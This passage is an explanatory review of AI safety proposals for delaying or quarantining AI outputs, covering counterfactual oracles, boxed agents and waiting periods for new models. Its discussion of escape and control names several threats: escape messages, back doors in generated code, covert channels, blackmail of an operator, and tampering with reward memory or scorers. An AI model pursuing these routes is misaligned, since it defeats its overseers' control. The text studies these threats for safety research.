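# Holding Back AI Outputs Until the System Is Switched Off or Replaced: Does the Delay Reduce Risk?

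## What it means to hold back an AI's outputs

A hold, or quarantine, is a period in which an AI system's output exists but its intended readers or users may not see or use it. The output might be a written answer, a computer program or a scientific finding. Some AI safety researchers have proposed holds to remove an AI's motive for manipulating whoever reads its work, and others to allow time to look for faults before anyone relies on it. People also use the same terms for rules that keep a whole model out of use for days or weeks after its training. This is a separate measure, since a company can hold one output while the model that produced it stays in use, or hold a model whose earlier outputs are already in circulation.

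Suppose a drug company asks an AI which small molecules might block a certain protein without damaging the liver. It wants a report that recommends compounds and explains how to make them, and a program that scores new candidates so its chemists can continue the search on their own computers. The AI works for a week and produces a 40-page report and a 2,000-line program, which nobody has opened yet. The work may be excellent, but it may also contain an honest mistake, or something the AI put there to serve a goal its developers never intended.

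### The four choices that define a hold

An instruction to hold back an AI's outputs "for a while" is too vague to follow. The company has to decide what to hold back, from whom, what event will end the hold (the release condition), and what to do in the meantime.

The company could read the report at once and hold back only the program, or do the reverse. The two need different handling because people must read the report to learn what it recommends, whereas engineers can run the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where code cannot reach real systems. Findings are also harder to hold back than files, because a chemist who has read that a certain compound works can tell others in a sentence, and locking up the other 39 pages then achieves little.

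Almost no hold keeps an output from everybody. If the company wants a toxicologist to check the report before the chemists see it, the toxicologist reads it first, with whatever risk that carries. Other holds apply to only one organisation. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a cooldown, a rule that new software may not be installed until it has been public for a set number of days. Most new packages wait seven days at Jurković's company, while anyone outside it can install them on the first day.

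A release condition can be a date, a passed check, the system's shutdown or its replacement by a newer one. Dates are the easiest to enforce but the worst at separating harmful outputs from harmless ones. In its first twelve days, the gate at Jurković's company blocked 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković looked at were normal releases. A date also requires a decision about when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) discusses waiting periods for whole models and treats the starting point as a separate choice. The period could start from the first saved version of the model, the final one, or any version similar enough to the one people will use. At the drug company, if the AI rewrote half of the program on its sixth day, a waiting period that started with the first draft would include time before the new code existed.

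Whether the hold is worthwhile often depends on what people do during it. The chemists could recompute some of the scores by another method, or engineers could run the program on made-up data and watch which files it touches. If they do nothing, they will know no more at the end of the hold than they did at the start.

Several established practices are holds that make these choices in particular ways. An embargo is an agreement to keep a finding from the public until a date or event, usually so that others can prepare. In a silent trial, an organisation runs an AI on live cases but hides its outputs from the people who decide. A hospital might do this with scans and later compare the AI's readings with the doctors'. Two other terms concern access to a model. Staged release gives a model to successively larger groups over time. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that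 built it, before or without public release, so a model that the public has never seen may already be doing a lot of work. Some holds apply inside the company too. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Oracles, episodes and switching off

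Much of the theory concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry that as systems grow more capable, their outputs may systematically steer decisions toward outcomes nobody asked for. This could happen without anything like malice. The paper's present-day example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which can reinforce a vulnerable person's dangerous belief.

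An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The drug company's AI comes close to being one, since it sends no emails and operates no laboratory equipment. The program is a borderline case because it is part of an answer but also acts once a chemist runs it.

Developers train many AI systems with a reward, a numerical score that training pushes the system to raise. The episode is the period over which that reward accumulates, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward. If the drug AI's score depends on how well its predictions match measurements already in a database, and the scoring finishes at the end of the week, its episode lasts a week. If the score depends instead on whether the company takes one of the compounds into trials next year, the episode lasts until next year, even if the machine has been off since spring. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017),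 in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explain why it matters where the episode ends for an oracle that answers many questions. If its reward accumulates across all of them, it might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination.

A system is halted when no copy of it is running. Halting takes more than closing a session, because a commercial model may be running for thousands of other customers at the same time. It takes much less than deletion, which means destroying every stored copy of the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the system behaves. After a halt, the weights can stay in storage, and anyone who has them can restart the system. If page 38 of the report recommends a second week of work by the same AI and the company agrees, it can bring the system back only if the system was halted rather than deleted. People disagree about whether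 the prospect of a restart could affect what a system writes.

A system is superseded when a newer one has replaced it in use. A superseded system may still be running somewhere, and a company can halt a system without having a better one to replace it. Replacement matters to holds mainly because the newer system may be able to examine the older one's outputs. The drug company might hold the 2,000-line program until it has a model that can read all of it more reliably than the older model wrote it.

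### Three ways an output can do harm

An AI can adapt to its reader over a conversation. If a chemist doubts the section on liver damage in an AI's report and asks the AI about it, each reply can depend on how the chemist took the last one, and over an hour the system can learn which considerations move this particular person. The report itself may suit its expected reader very well, but it doesn't change in response to the reader. So if the company halts the AI before anyone opens the report, and leaves it halted, the AI can't cause harm by adapting to the reader's responses. Holding the report for thirty days doesn't prevent this harm by itself, because the chemist can open it on the thirty-first day and ask the same model to explain an unclear page.

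Text or code can also cause harm whenever someone uses it, whether or not the AI that wrote it is still running. The program might copy the company's files to an outside address, or quietly raise the scores of one family of compounds. A synthesis route in the report might produce a poisonous by-product. Waiting doesn't remove such faults, but it may help if someone finds them in the meantime. That depends on how well they are hidden and how hard anyone looks.

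Some outputs are accurate and useful but dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, a program that ranks molecules by how little they damage the liver can also be used to find the most damaging ones. Checking the program for errors or sabotage won't reveal this danger, because it contains neither, and the danger exists whether or not the AI was misaligned. Bengio and colleagues aim to design an honest predictor, but their safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse of it. Holding back such outputs can still help if people use the time to build defences, or if it leads to a decision about who should ever have access to them, but otherwise it only delays the harm.

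A hold may therefore fully prevent one of these harms and do nothing about another, even when all three outputs are in the same folder. Shutting the AI down deals with the conversation but doesn't change the sabotaged code. Thorough inspectors might catch the sabotage but still judge the dangerous ranking program to be sound.

### Where the idea came from

The problem of confining a program predates worries about superintelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy traces it to Butler Lampson, who in 1973 asked how to confine a program so that it could pass information only to the program that called it. Lampson distinguished legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, from covert ones that were never meant to carry messages. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that signals in Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Under one of Lampson's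 rules, if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second must be confined as well. The drug company's AI hands its 2,000-line program to chemists to run instead of calling it, but the same reasoning seems to apply, because confining the AI is of limited use if its code then runs unconfined.

Around 2012 several researchers applied this thinking to AI that might be far more intelligent than its keepers. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) took up a problem posed by the philosopher David Chalmers and proposed a protocol for tighter confinement. The stated hope was only that confinement might delay the harm while people drew some benefit from the system, and Yampolskiy wrote in a later essay that secure long-term confinement was unlikely. At its strictest, the protocol allowed only questions with two equally likely answers that people could also work out for themselves.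 Each answer was therefore a single bit, which leaves very little room for a hidden message. The protocol would also rule out a 40-page report, and it is hard to think of a question worth asking a superintelligence that it would allow.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, examined the oracle in detail in their 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*. A related report from the institute, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, judged oracles strictly safer than general AIs but "not particularly safe", since people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering and may come to depend on the answers. Perfect containment does not solve these problems. Armstrong and O'Rourke later wrote that an AI restricted to giving answers can still affect the world through them, for instance by feigning benevolence or offering bribes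 until its controllers let it out.

Some people have tried to test that fear with the AI-box experiment, in which one person plays a confined AI, another plays a gatekeeper who can release it, and the two talk by text chat. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI in five games, with gatekeepers who had to listen for at least two hours, and Justin Corwin played it in 26 games with no time limit. Both persuaded the gatekeeper to release them in many games, though not all. These games are weak evidence about AI because the players were human, Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him to take part, and the text of his games remains unpublished. The games also tested only live conversation, so they do not show how a gatekeeper would respond to a finished document whose author could no longer reply.

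More recent work focuses less on an oracle trying to escape and more on how its answers affect events. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an oracle's answers inform the decisions of users who do act, so even a question-answering system can count as an agent that acts on the world indirectly. Its answers can have this effect even if the oracle has no goals. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9 may make that probability correct. If several answers would each prove correct once published, whatever selects the answer also determines the startup's chance of success. Holding back an answer delays its influence on events until somebody reads it.

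Researchers have responded by trying to change the oracle itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed, among other designs, a counterfactual oracle that answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. Bengio and colleagues would intervene earlier, by training a predictor so that it never develops preferences about the effects of its predictions. They describe earlier work as trying to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed.

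This history has produced three positions on holding back outputs. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument supports switching the system off before anyone reads its output, because a system whose episode has ended can gain nothing from what its readers then do. Proposals such as annawang's instead use the delay to give people and newer AI systems time to check an output, or a whole model, before anyone depends on it. The third position opposes both and holds that nobody should rely on delay, because someone eventually reads the text or runs the code and, according to the AI Alignment Forum page, merely showing people an AI's words carries some risk.

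## The case for switching the system off before anyone reads

An AI that gains nothing from what happens after people read its answer has no reason to write the answer for its effect on them. This is the main theoretical argument for holding back an output until the system has halted. The argument applies to each output separately, so the model can stay in use as long as each run ends before anyone reads its output.

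Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't weaken as AI improves. Someone who inspects a 40-page report for manipulation may miss it if the AI that wrote the report is more capable than they are. But an AI with nothing to gain from manipulating its readers has no reason to do so, however skilled it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke could therefore treat their oracle as arbitrarily intelligent, reasoning that a safeguard that works in the hardest case also gives assurance in easier ones. They didn't have to estimate how powerful AI will become or how easily people fall for manipulation.

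The same reasoning applies to sabotage. A back door in the drug company's scoring program is useful only after a chemist runs it, and by then the AI's reward is settled. The reasoning does not cover honest mistakes or misuse, since neither depends on the AI's motives.

### One answer that leads to escape

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the oracle's situation as a very small Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. The oracle starts just after someone has asked it a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs lead to an end state with an ordinary reward. At least one, called e, is a message that eventually leads somebody to release the oracle, and release brings the highest possible reward. The model doesn't specify what e says or why it works. If the best honest answer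 brings a reward of 0.9 and escape brings 1, an oracle that maximises reward will send e.

The operators could instead switch the oracle off, which ends the episode, before anyone reads its output. The message e might still persuade its reader to start the machine again. But the oracle's reward is already fixed by then, so e earns no more reward than any other output and the oracle no longer has a motive to send it.

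The AI no longer has a motive to send anything else either. The drug company's AI would earn the same reward for a careful report on liver damage, 40 blank pages or the escape message. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this arrangement safe but totally useless. It is not completely safe, because an oracle that is indifferent between its outputs has no reason to avoid the escape message. But if it chose at random among billions of possible texts, it would almost never pick that one, so the practical problem is that the oracle is useless. To get useful work out of an oracle that is off before anyone reads its output, its designers need a reward that depends on how good the answer is but not on how it affects its readers.

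### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle gets such a reward through a random draw made after it has answered. Usually the operators switch the oracle off at once, with a reward of zero, and then read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure, and no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system instead stores it, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came. The oracle doesn't know which of these will happen when it writes its answer.

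Let F be the quantity that the question asks about, such as a company's profit, and let o be the oracle's answer. E is the event of an erasure, and I_E is a number that equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. S(F, o) is the score for answering o when the outcome turns out to be F. The oracle's reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Multiplying by I_E sets the score to zero whenever people read the answer, so the oracle's expected reward depends only on the cases in which nobody reads it.

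A common choice of score is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign in front. Write m for the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The error F − o is then the sum of two parts: F − m, which the oracle can't control, and m − o, which it can. Squaring the sum gives

(F − o)² = (F − m)² + 2(F − m)(m − o) + (m − o)²

The middle term averages out to zero, because F − m is zero on average. If the probability of an erasure is p, what remains is

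expected reward = −p · [V + (m − o)²]

where V is the variance of F in the erased cases, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. Nobody sees o in those cases, so o can change neither V nor m. The oracle does best by making (m − o)² zero, which means answering o = m. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it.

Suppose m is 6 and the draw erases one answer in a hundred. Compared with an answer of 6, an answer of 8 lowers the expected reward by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. This penalty is small, but it is enough to break the tie that made the simpler design useless. The system also has a reason not to send e, the escape message. If people read e, the reward is zero whatever they do next. If the draw erases e, the scorer treats it as a forecast, presumably a terrible one, so sending it lowers the expected reward.

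Everitt, Ortega and colleagues restate the design as graphs in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019). The arrows show what an agent's decision can affect and what its reward depends on. For an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the world, because people read the answer, and another runs from the world to the reward, so the system has an incentive to influence events. In the counterfactual design, when people read the answer, the reward is set to zero, which removes the arrows into the reward. When the answer is scored, it is erased, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The system therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence events at the same time.

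A better scoring rule might be a simpler remedy than hiding forecasts, but it can't solve the problem in every case. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting what they actually expect. But most of the theory behind such rules assumes that the forecast has no effect on the outcome, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, quoting a 1956 statement of the assumption. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption and looked for scores that would still reward a forecast matching the forecaster's beliefs after its publication. They could get as close as they liked for yes-or-no predictions with limited influence. They showed that this is impossible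 for predictions with more than two possible outcomes, and in their simulations the error was often above 5 to 10%. Erasure avoids the problem by ensuring that the forecast has no effect on the outcome in any case that counts towards the reward.

### A forecast that changes the profit

The drawback of this fix is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, and reading the forecast can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stays unread, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so company 20 makes 6. If investors and customers see the forecast, the profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6 for company 20, people read the forecast, and the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

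They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to make these forecasts, using only cases in which the forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in cases where people read the forecast. Further training would not have helped, because the network had correctly learned to predict what happens when no one reads the forecast.

By contrast, a forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would raise its next forecast for the same company to 7.8 after a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. That would produce a profit of 8.88, and a forecast of 8.88 would produce about 9.53. The forecasts would keep rising until they reached 10.5, where the prediction comes true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecaster would then be perfectly accurate, but it would also have pushed the company's profit 75% above its unread level, though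 nobody had asked it to. A forecaster that accounted for its own influence could go straight to 10.5. In this example only one forecast is self-fulfilling. Where several are, as with the startup founder in Heitzig's example, the forecaster can also choose among them.

The experiment is good evidence about what the oracle's answers mean, but it hardly tests safety, because the network had no escape message to send and no reader to model. The case for safety therefore depends on the derivation and its assumptions.

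For some questions, people want to know what would happen if no one read the prediction. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks hope for a self-defeating prediction, because they want to be warned in time to prevent the harm. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read would do badly by giving such a warning, since the people who heeded it would make it false. A counterfactual oracle is not penalized for predicting a flood that its readers then prevent.

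### Sealing the reader in with the AI

Another option is to let someone read while the AI is running and hold back everything else. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a setup in which the operator sits in a sealed room with the computer. The AI, called BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Information can't leave the room while the door is shut. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the AI gets zero reward for any steps left in the episode.

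BoMAI chooses its actions only to raise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect anything outside until the operator walks out, and by then it has received all of the episode's reward. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to it, however intelligent it is.

The paper identifies a gap in this reasoning. BoMAI has to learn a model of its world, and that model might be wrong. Its rewards are stored as numbers in the computer's memory, so a capable agent might come to believe that its reward is the stored number and not the one the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always matched, so everything the agent has seen fits either belief equally well.

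The remedy is to bias the agent against the troublesome belief from the start. BoMAI weighs many possible models of its world, and each model's starting weight is roughly proportional to β raised to the power of the memory it needs during an episode, where β is between 0 and 1, so models that need more memory start with less weight. A model that tracks how the outside world responds to the agent during the episode should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if, in that model, an episode's rewards do not depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode have caused.

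They prove two main results. First, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. Second, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1. Both results assume that the models BoMAI considers from the start include a true model of its environment. The first also assumes that the mentor's actual policy is among those BoMAI considers from the start. The second also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than a true one.

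The assumption about memory is the least familiar of these, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the longer version of the paper, offers some evidence for it. For each of ten simulated control tasks, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network among those that performed above the median. Tasks with two to four variables needed layers of 8 to 24 units, while two walking tasks with 24 variables needed layers of 400 and 1,600. Larger worlds therefore seem to need larger models, but the two walking tasks differ fourfold in network size despite having the same number of variables, so something else also affects the size needed. The paper presents the comparison only as a preliminary test.

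The safety theorem also describes only the agent's long-run behavior, with no limit on how long that takes to arrive. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans for it. No one could build BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers of practical systems can borrow its features.

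The sealed room delays outputs only for the people outside it. The operator inside reads each message as it appears and replies, so BoMAI can adapt to its reader throughout the episode, which the counterfactual oracle cannot do. The operator's feedback lets BoMAI work on tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically, such as proposing a research agenda, but it also makes the operator's approval the source of reward. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to convince the operator, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference.

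Cohen and colleagues regard that as a failure people can safely work on, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. They worry more about blackmail, where the AI might threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the AI could act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. That seems right if the operator recognises the threat and keeps a clear head, but it means that safety depends partly on the operator's judgment.

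### What the argument assumes

The argument so far depends on the reward being confined to the episode. If an oracle is also rewarded for later questions, it has a reason to choose answers that make those questions easier. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, which might do well by making the world more predictable. It is easy to write down a reward that stops at the end of the episode, but Wei Dai warns in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) that training may still produce a model that pursues something else. Whether real systems would pursue only the reward within the episode is an open question. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that would help later systems without being rewarded for it.

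Once the AI is shut down, nothing readers do can be allowed to affect its reward. Resuming the same run to ask a follow-up question would break this condition. Feedback can also break it, less obviously. If the drug company halts the AI, reads the report, rates it out of ten and uses the rating to train the system further, the rating rewards the AI for its effect on the reader, even though it wasn't running when the reader saw the report. Bengio and colleagues object to training on human ratings for much this reason. Their own predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and they rule out any way for the consequences of its published answers to influence its training.

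The scorer must also be impossible to manipulate. Wei Dai's version keeps it as simple as possible. The oracle's output sits in protected storage until a program measures its distance from the true value. This leaves little to attack when the answer is a number, but more when it is the drug company's 2,000-line program, because scoring a program usually means running it. Alex Turner objected in the comments on Wei Dai's post that even a simple scorer is a physical machine, and that relying on it to be hard to hack brings back the difficulties of confining an AI. The source of the true values also needs protection, because an oracle that expected a hostile government or another AI to take over its training data might give answers that suit the new owner.

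The random draw needs the same protection as the scorer. With a score of −(F − o)², the oracle gets at most zero when its answer is scored and exactly zero when people read it, so an oracle that could influence the draw would have an incentive to make being read more likely. An oracle that could only predict the draw could still answer well when it expected to be scored and give any answer at all when it expected to be read.

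Finally, erasure works only if nobody responds to it by asking a second oracle the same question. If the investors who follow company 20 do this and read the replacement's answer of 6, the company makes 7.8. The original oracle is rewarded for predicting what happens after an erasure, so it should have answered about 7.8. With two replacements in line, the original's best answer rises to about 8.88, and it approaches 10.5 as the line gets longer. Asking again brings back the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was supposed to eliminate. A rival firm's oracle could have the same effect, as a commenter on Wei Dai's post noted, because people can still read its forecast after the first firm erases its own.

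A stranger version of this problem came up in the discussion of Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful to ask an oracle. One entrant suggested asking it to predict the message that people would most want to send back to themselves from a week in the future. The same entrant then noticed that a hostile AI that arose during that week could write the message itself, and the oracle would pass it on by predicting accurately. If people asked such questions every week, a hostile AI that arose decades later could send a message to the present through a chain of accurate forecasts. A partial remedy suggested in the discussion is to stop using oracles for N days after an erasure involving a forecast N days ahead. This breaks the chain, although a hostile AI that arises within the N days could still send a message back one step.

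### Which questions it can answer

The counterfactual oracle can answer questions about anything that people can specify in advance and measure by the end of the episode. People must take the measurement even when nobody reads the answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and gives the result to the scorer. The drug company could ask what a liver-cell test will show for each of 500 compounds, provided it ran the tests after every erasure. The oracle can answer all 500 questions at once, with the scores added together, because the design doesn't limit the length of an answer. With a suitable scoring rule, it can also name the most likely result and give its probability.

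The design suits questions about liver cells particularly well because the cells don't respond to forecasts, so the correct answer is the same whether or not anyone reads it. Forecasts of share prices, elections and company profits are harder to use, since the people who read them can change the outcome. For those, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design, an oracle that may choose only from a short list of answers its designers consider safe. People read its answer before the episode ends, so its safety comes from the list rather than from a delay.

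Some questions that look impossible to score can be scored if they are reworded. Armstrong's *Contest* imagines a funder choosing which of a million research projects to support. Nobody can measure in advance which is best, but the funder can promise that, after an erasure, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. The oracle then names the team it predicts would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. Another entry proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on a research forum over some future period, and scoring the answer by its similarity to the posts people actually wrote. The drug company could likewise get its 40-page report by asking the AI to predict the report its own chemists would write. The report would be only about as good as one the chemists could produce, but the company would usually get it much sooner.

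After each erasure, the chemists would have to write the report themselves. The company would choose how often the draw erases an answer. If it erases half the answers, the company loses half of what it paid for. If it erases one in a hundred, an oracle that learns only from erased cases and needs 1,000 of them has to answer about 100,000 questions. Holtman's variant avoids this waste by placing the erasures in the model that the AI uses for planning. The AI then plans as if its answer might go unread, while its users read every answer. This works only if the designers can specify the planning model.

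The hold itself adds almost no burden by comparison. The report can be released when the episode ends, which for most answers is as soon as the oracle finishes writing. Once the AI has halted and its reward is fixed, holding the report for another month has no further effect on its incentives.

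## The case for waiting until the output or the system has been checked

Holding the output for another month can still be worthwhile because people can use the time to look for faults. This second argument for delay does not depend on the AI's motives. If the drug company's 2,000-line program overstates the safety of one family of compounds, a chemist who recomputes the scores may notice, whether the AI planted the fault or made a mistake.

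The value of the hold depends on how many faults the checkers find. Suppose one program in ten has a serious fault, and a month of testing exposes four out of five such faults. If the company repairs what it finds, the share of faulty programs falls from 10% to 2%. If nobody tests the programs, the share stays at 10% however long the hold lasts. The same reasoning applies to a single output or a whole model, whether or not the AI is still running.

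### Silent trials in hospitals

The silent trial is the clearest existing example. The AI makes a hidden prediction for each new patient, staff treat the patient as they otherwise would, and evaluators compare the stored prediction with the outcome once it is known. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also call this a shadow trial and argue that medical AI lacks evidence of how products perform where they are used.

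During a silent trial, each prediction is withheld from clinicians, but the decision at the end is about the whole system. If the withheld predictions were good, clinicians may see later ones.

Hiding the predictions protects patients from a bad model and makes the results easier to interpret. If a doctor acts on a warning and the patient recovers, the warning can look like a false alarm. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) points out more generally that a model whose predictions trigger action becomes part of the treatment and can alter the data that people later use to judge it. Company forecasts that change profits raise the same problem. A silent trial solves it much as the counterfactual oracle does, by scoring predictions that nobody has acted on.

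*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The researchers ran the model that had best predicted how long a child would stay on the hospital's own computers for the first six months of 2024. It made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions to the heart services. The researchers stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and compared them with the actual lengths of stay, month by month. A monthly breakdown can show whether a model that starts well gets worse as the patients or the hospital's routines change.

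Silent trials also help a hospital set up a system. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) reports a British trial of AI for chest X-rays in which reviewers examined the hidden findings afterwards and used them to adjust the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. No radiologist saw the findings while treating a patient, so there was no risk of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's judgment.

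An older trial best shows what a hidden period can reveal. *The silent trial* (2022) tested a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction. The researchers measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen infant with the condition than to one without it. The model scored 0.90 in development, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers found changes in the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys among the obstructed cases, and the format of the images. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

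One kidney model isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but the case illustrates the argument well because the failure had nothing to do with the model's motives and there was no sign of it in the developers' own data. The hospital learned of it only by running the model on new patients and waiting for the outcomes.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that these trials have received less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical evaluation. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), no formal guidance for them exists and reports of them vary widely. A hospital therefore has to decide largely for itself how long the outputs should stay hidden and what score should end the trial.

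The drug company could run a silent trial by having its AI predict the results of liver-cell tests that its chemists already plan to do, and hiding the predictions from them until the results are in. This works because the results arrive soon and the chemists don't need the AI to get them. A silent trial is much harder with a model that writes code for training the next model. If the engineers never use the hidden code, they can't see what it would have done, so they need another way to test the model.

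### Waiting periods for new models

Two proposals from November 2026 would make AI companies wait before using a new model internally, and both would hold back access to the whole model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already explained why checks just before public release come too late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that use inside the company could itself involve unacceptable misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model's weights is risky because someone might steal them. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expresses the same worry in the title *Beware delaying public deployment*, and the subtitle makes an exception for companies that also delay development and internal deployment.

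One of the two proposals comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who outlines a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. According to the details quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to enhance the capabilities of future ones for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially.

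Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, that companies have used models for over many years. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor would build the next. Models can't do this yet, but Amodei thinks they may soon. The waiting period is meant to set a boundary between the two ends.

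The wait is therefore mainly a limit on speed, and it would slow the cycle somewhat even if nobody tested the model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a delay of only about four months, because research would continue with the best older model. Other parts of Amodei's framework provide the checking. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. A waiting period would give those testers some time before the company's research came to rely on the new model.

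Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter, voluntary version of this waiting period. Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Parekh notes that the company can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. This exemption lets people study the model, but it also means that employees are already using it and reading its outputs.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, and presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström objects that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei responds to such demands that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build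 powerful AI first.

Amodei's essay also reports three other delays, which are easy to confuse with the 14-day wait and with one another. The first is a delay to pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of a model's training. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted this. The delay isn't a hold, because the model doesn't exist yet.

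Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It also limited the use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the statements about both measures but applies the six-week figure to them, while the essay applies it to the pretraining.

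These measures have different release conditions. The 14-day wait ends on a set date, whatever anyone has found. The pause in releases ends when the classifiers are good enough. The pretraining delay has both an earliest end date and a condition, since Amodei says the company will extend it if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory in January. Such conditions fit the purpose of waiting better than a date does, but they leave the company to judge its own work unless someone else also judges it.

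According to The Straits Times, the pretraining delay freed Anthropic's staff to work on monitoring and security, and helped the company repair more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It is hard to say how much risk this removed without knowing how serious the issues were or how many the company would have fixed anyway.

### Filing a model's fingerprint with an auditor

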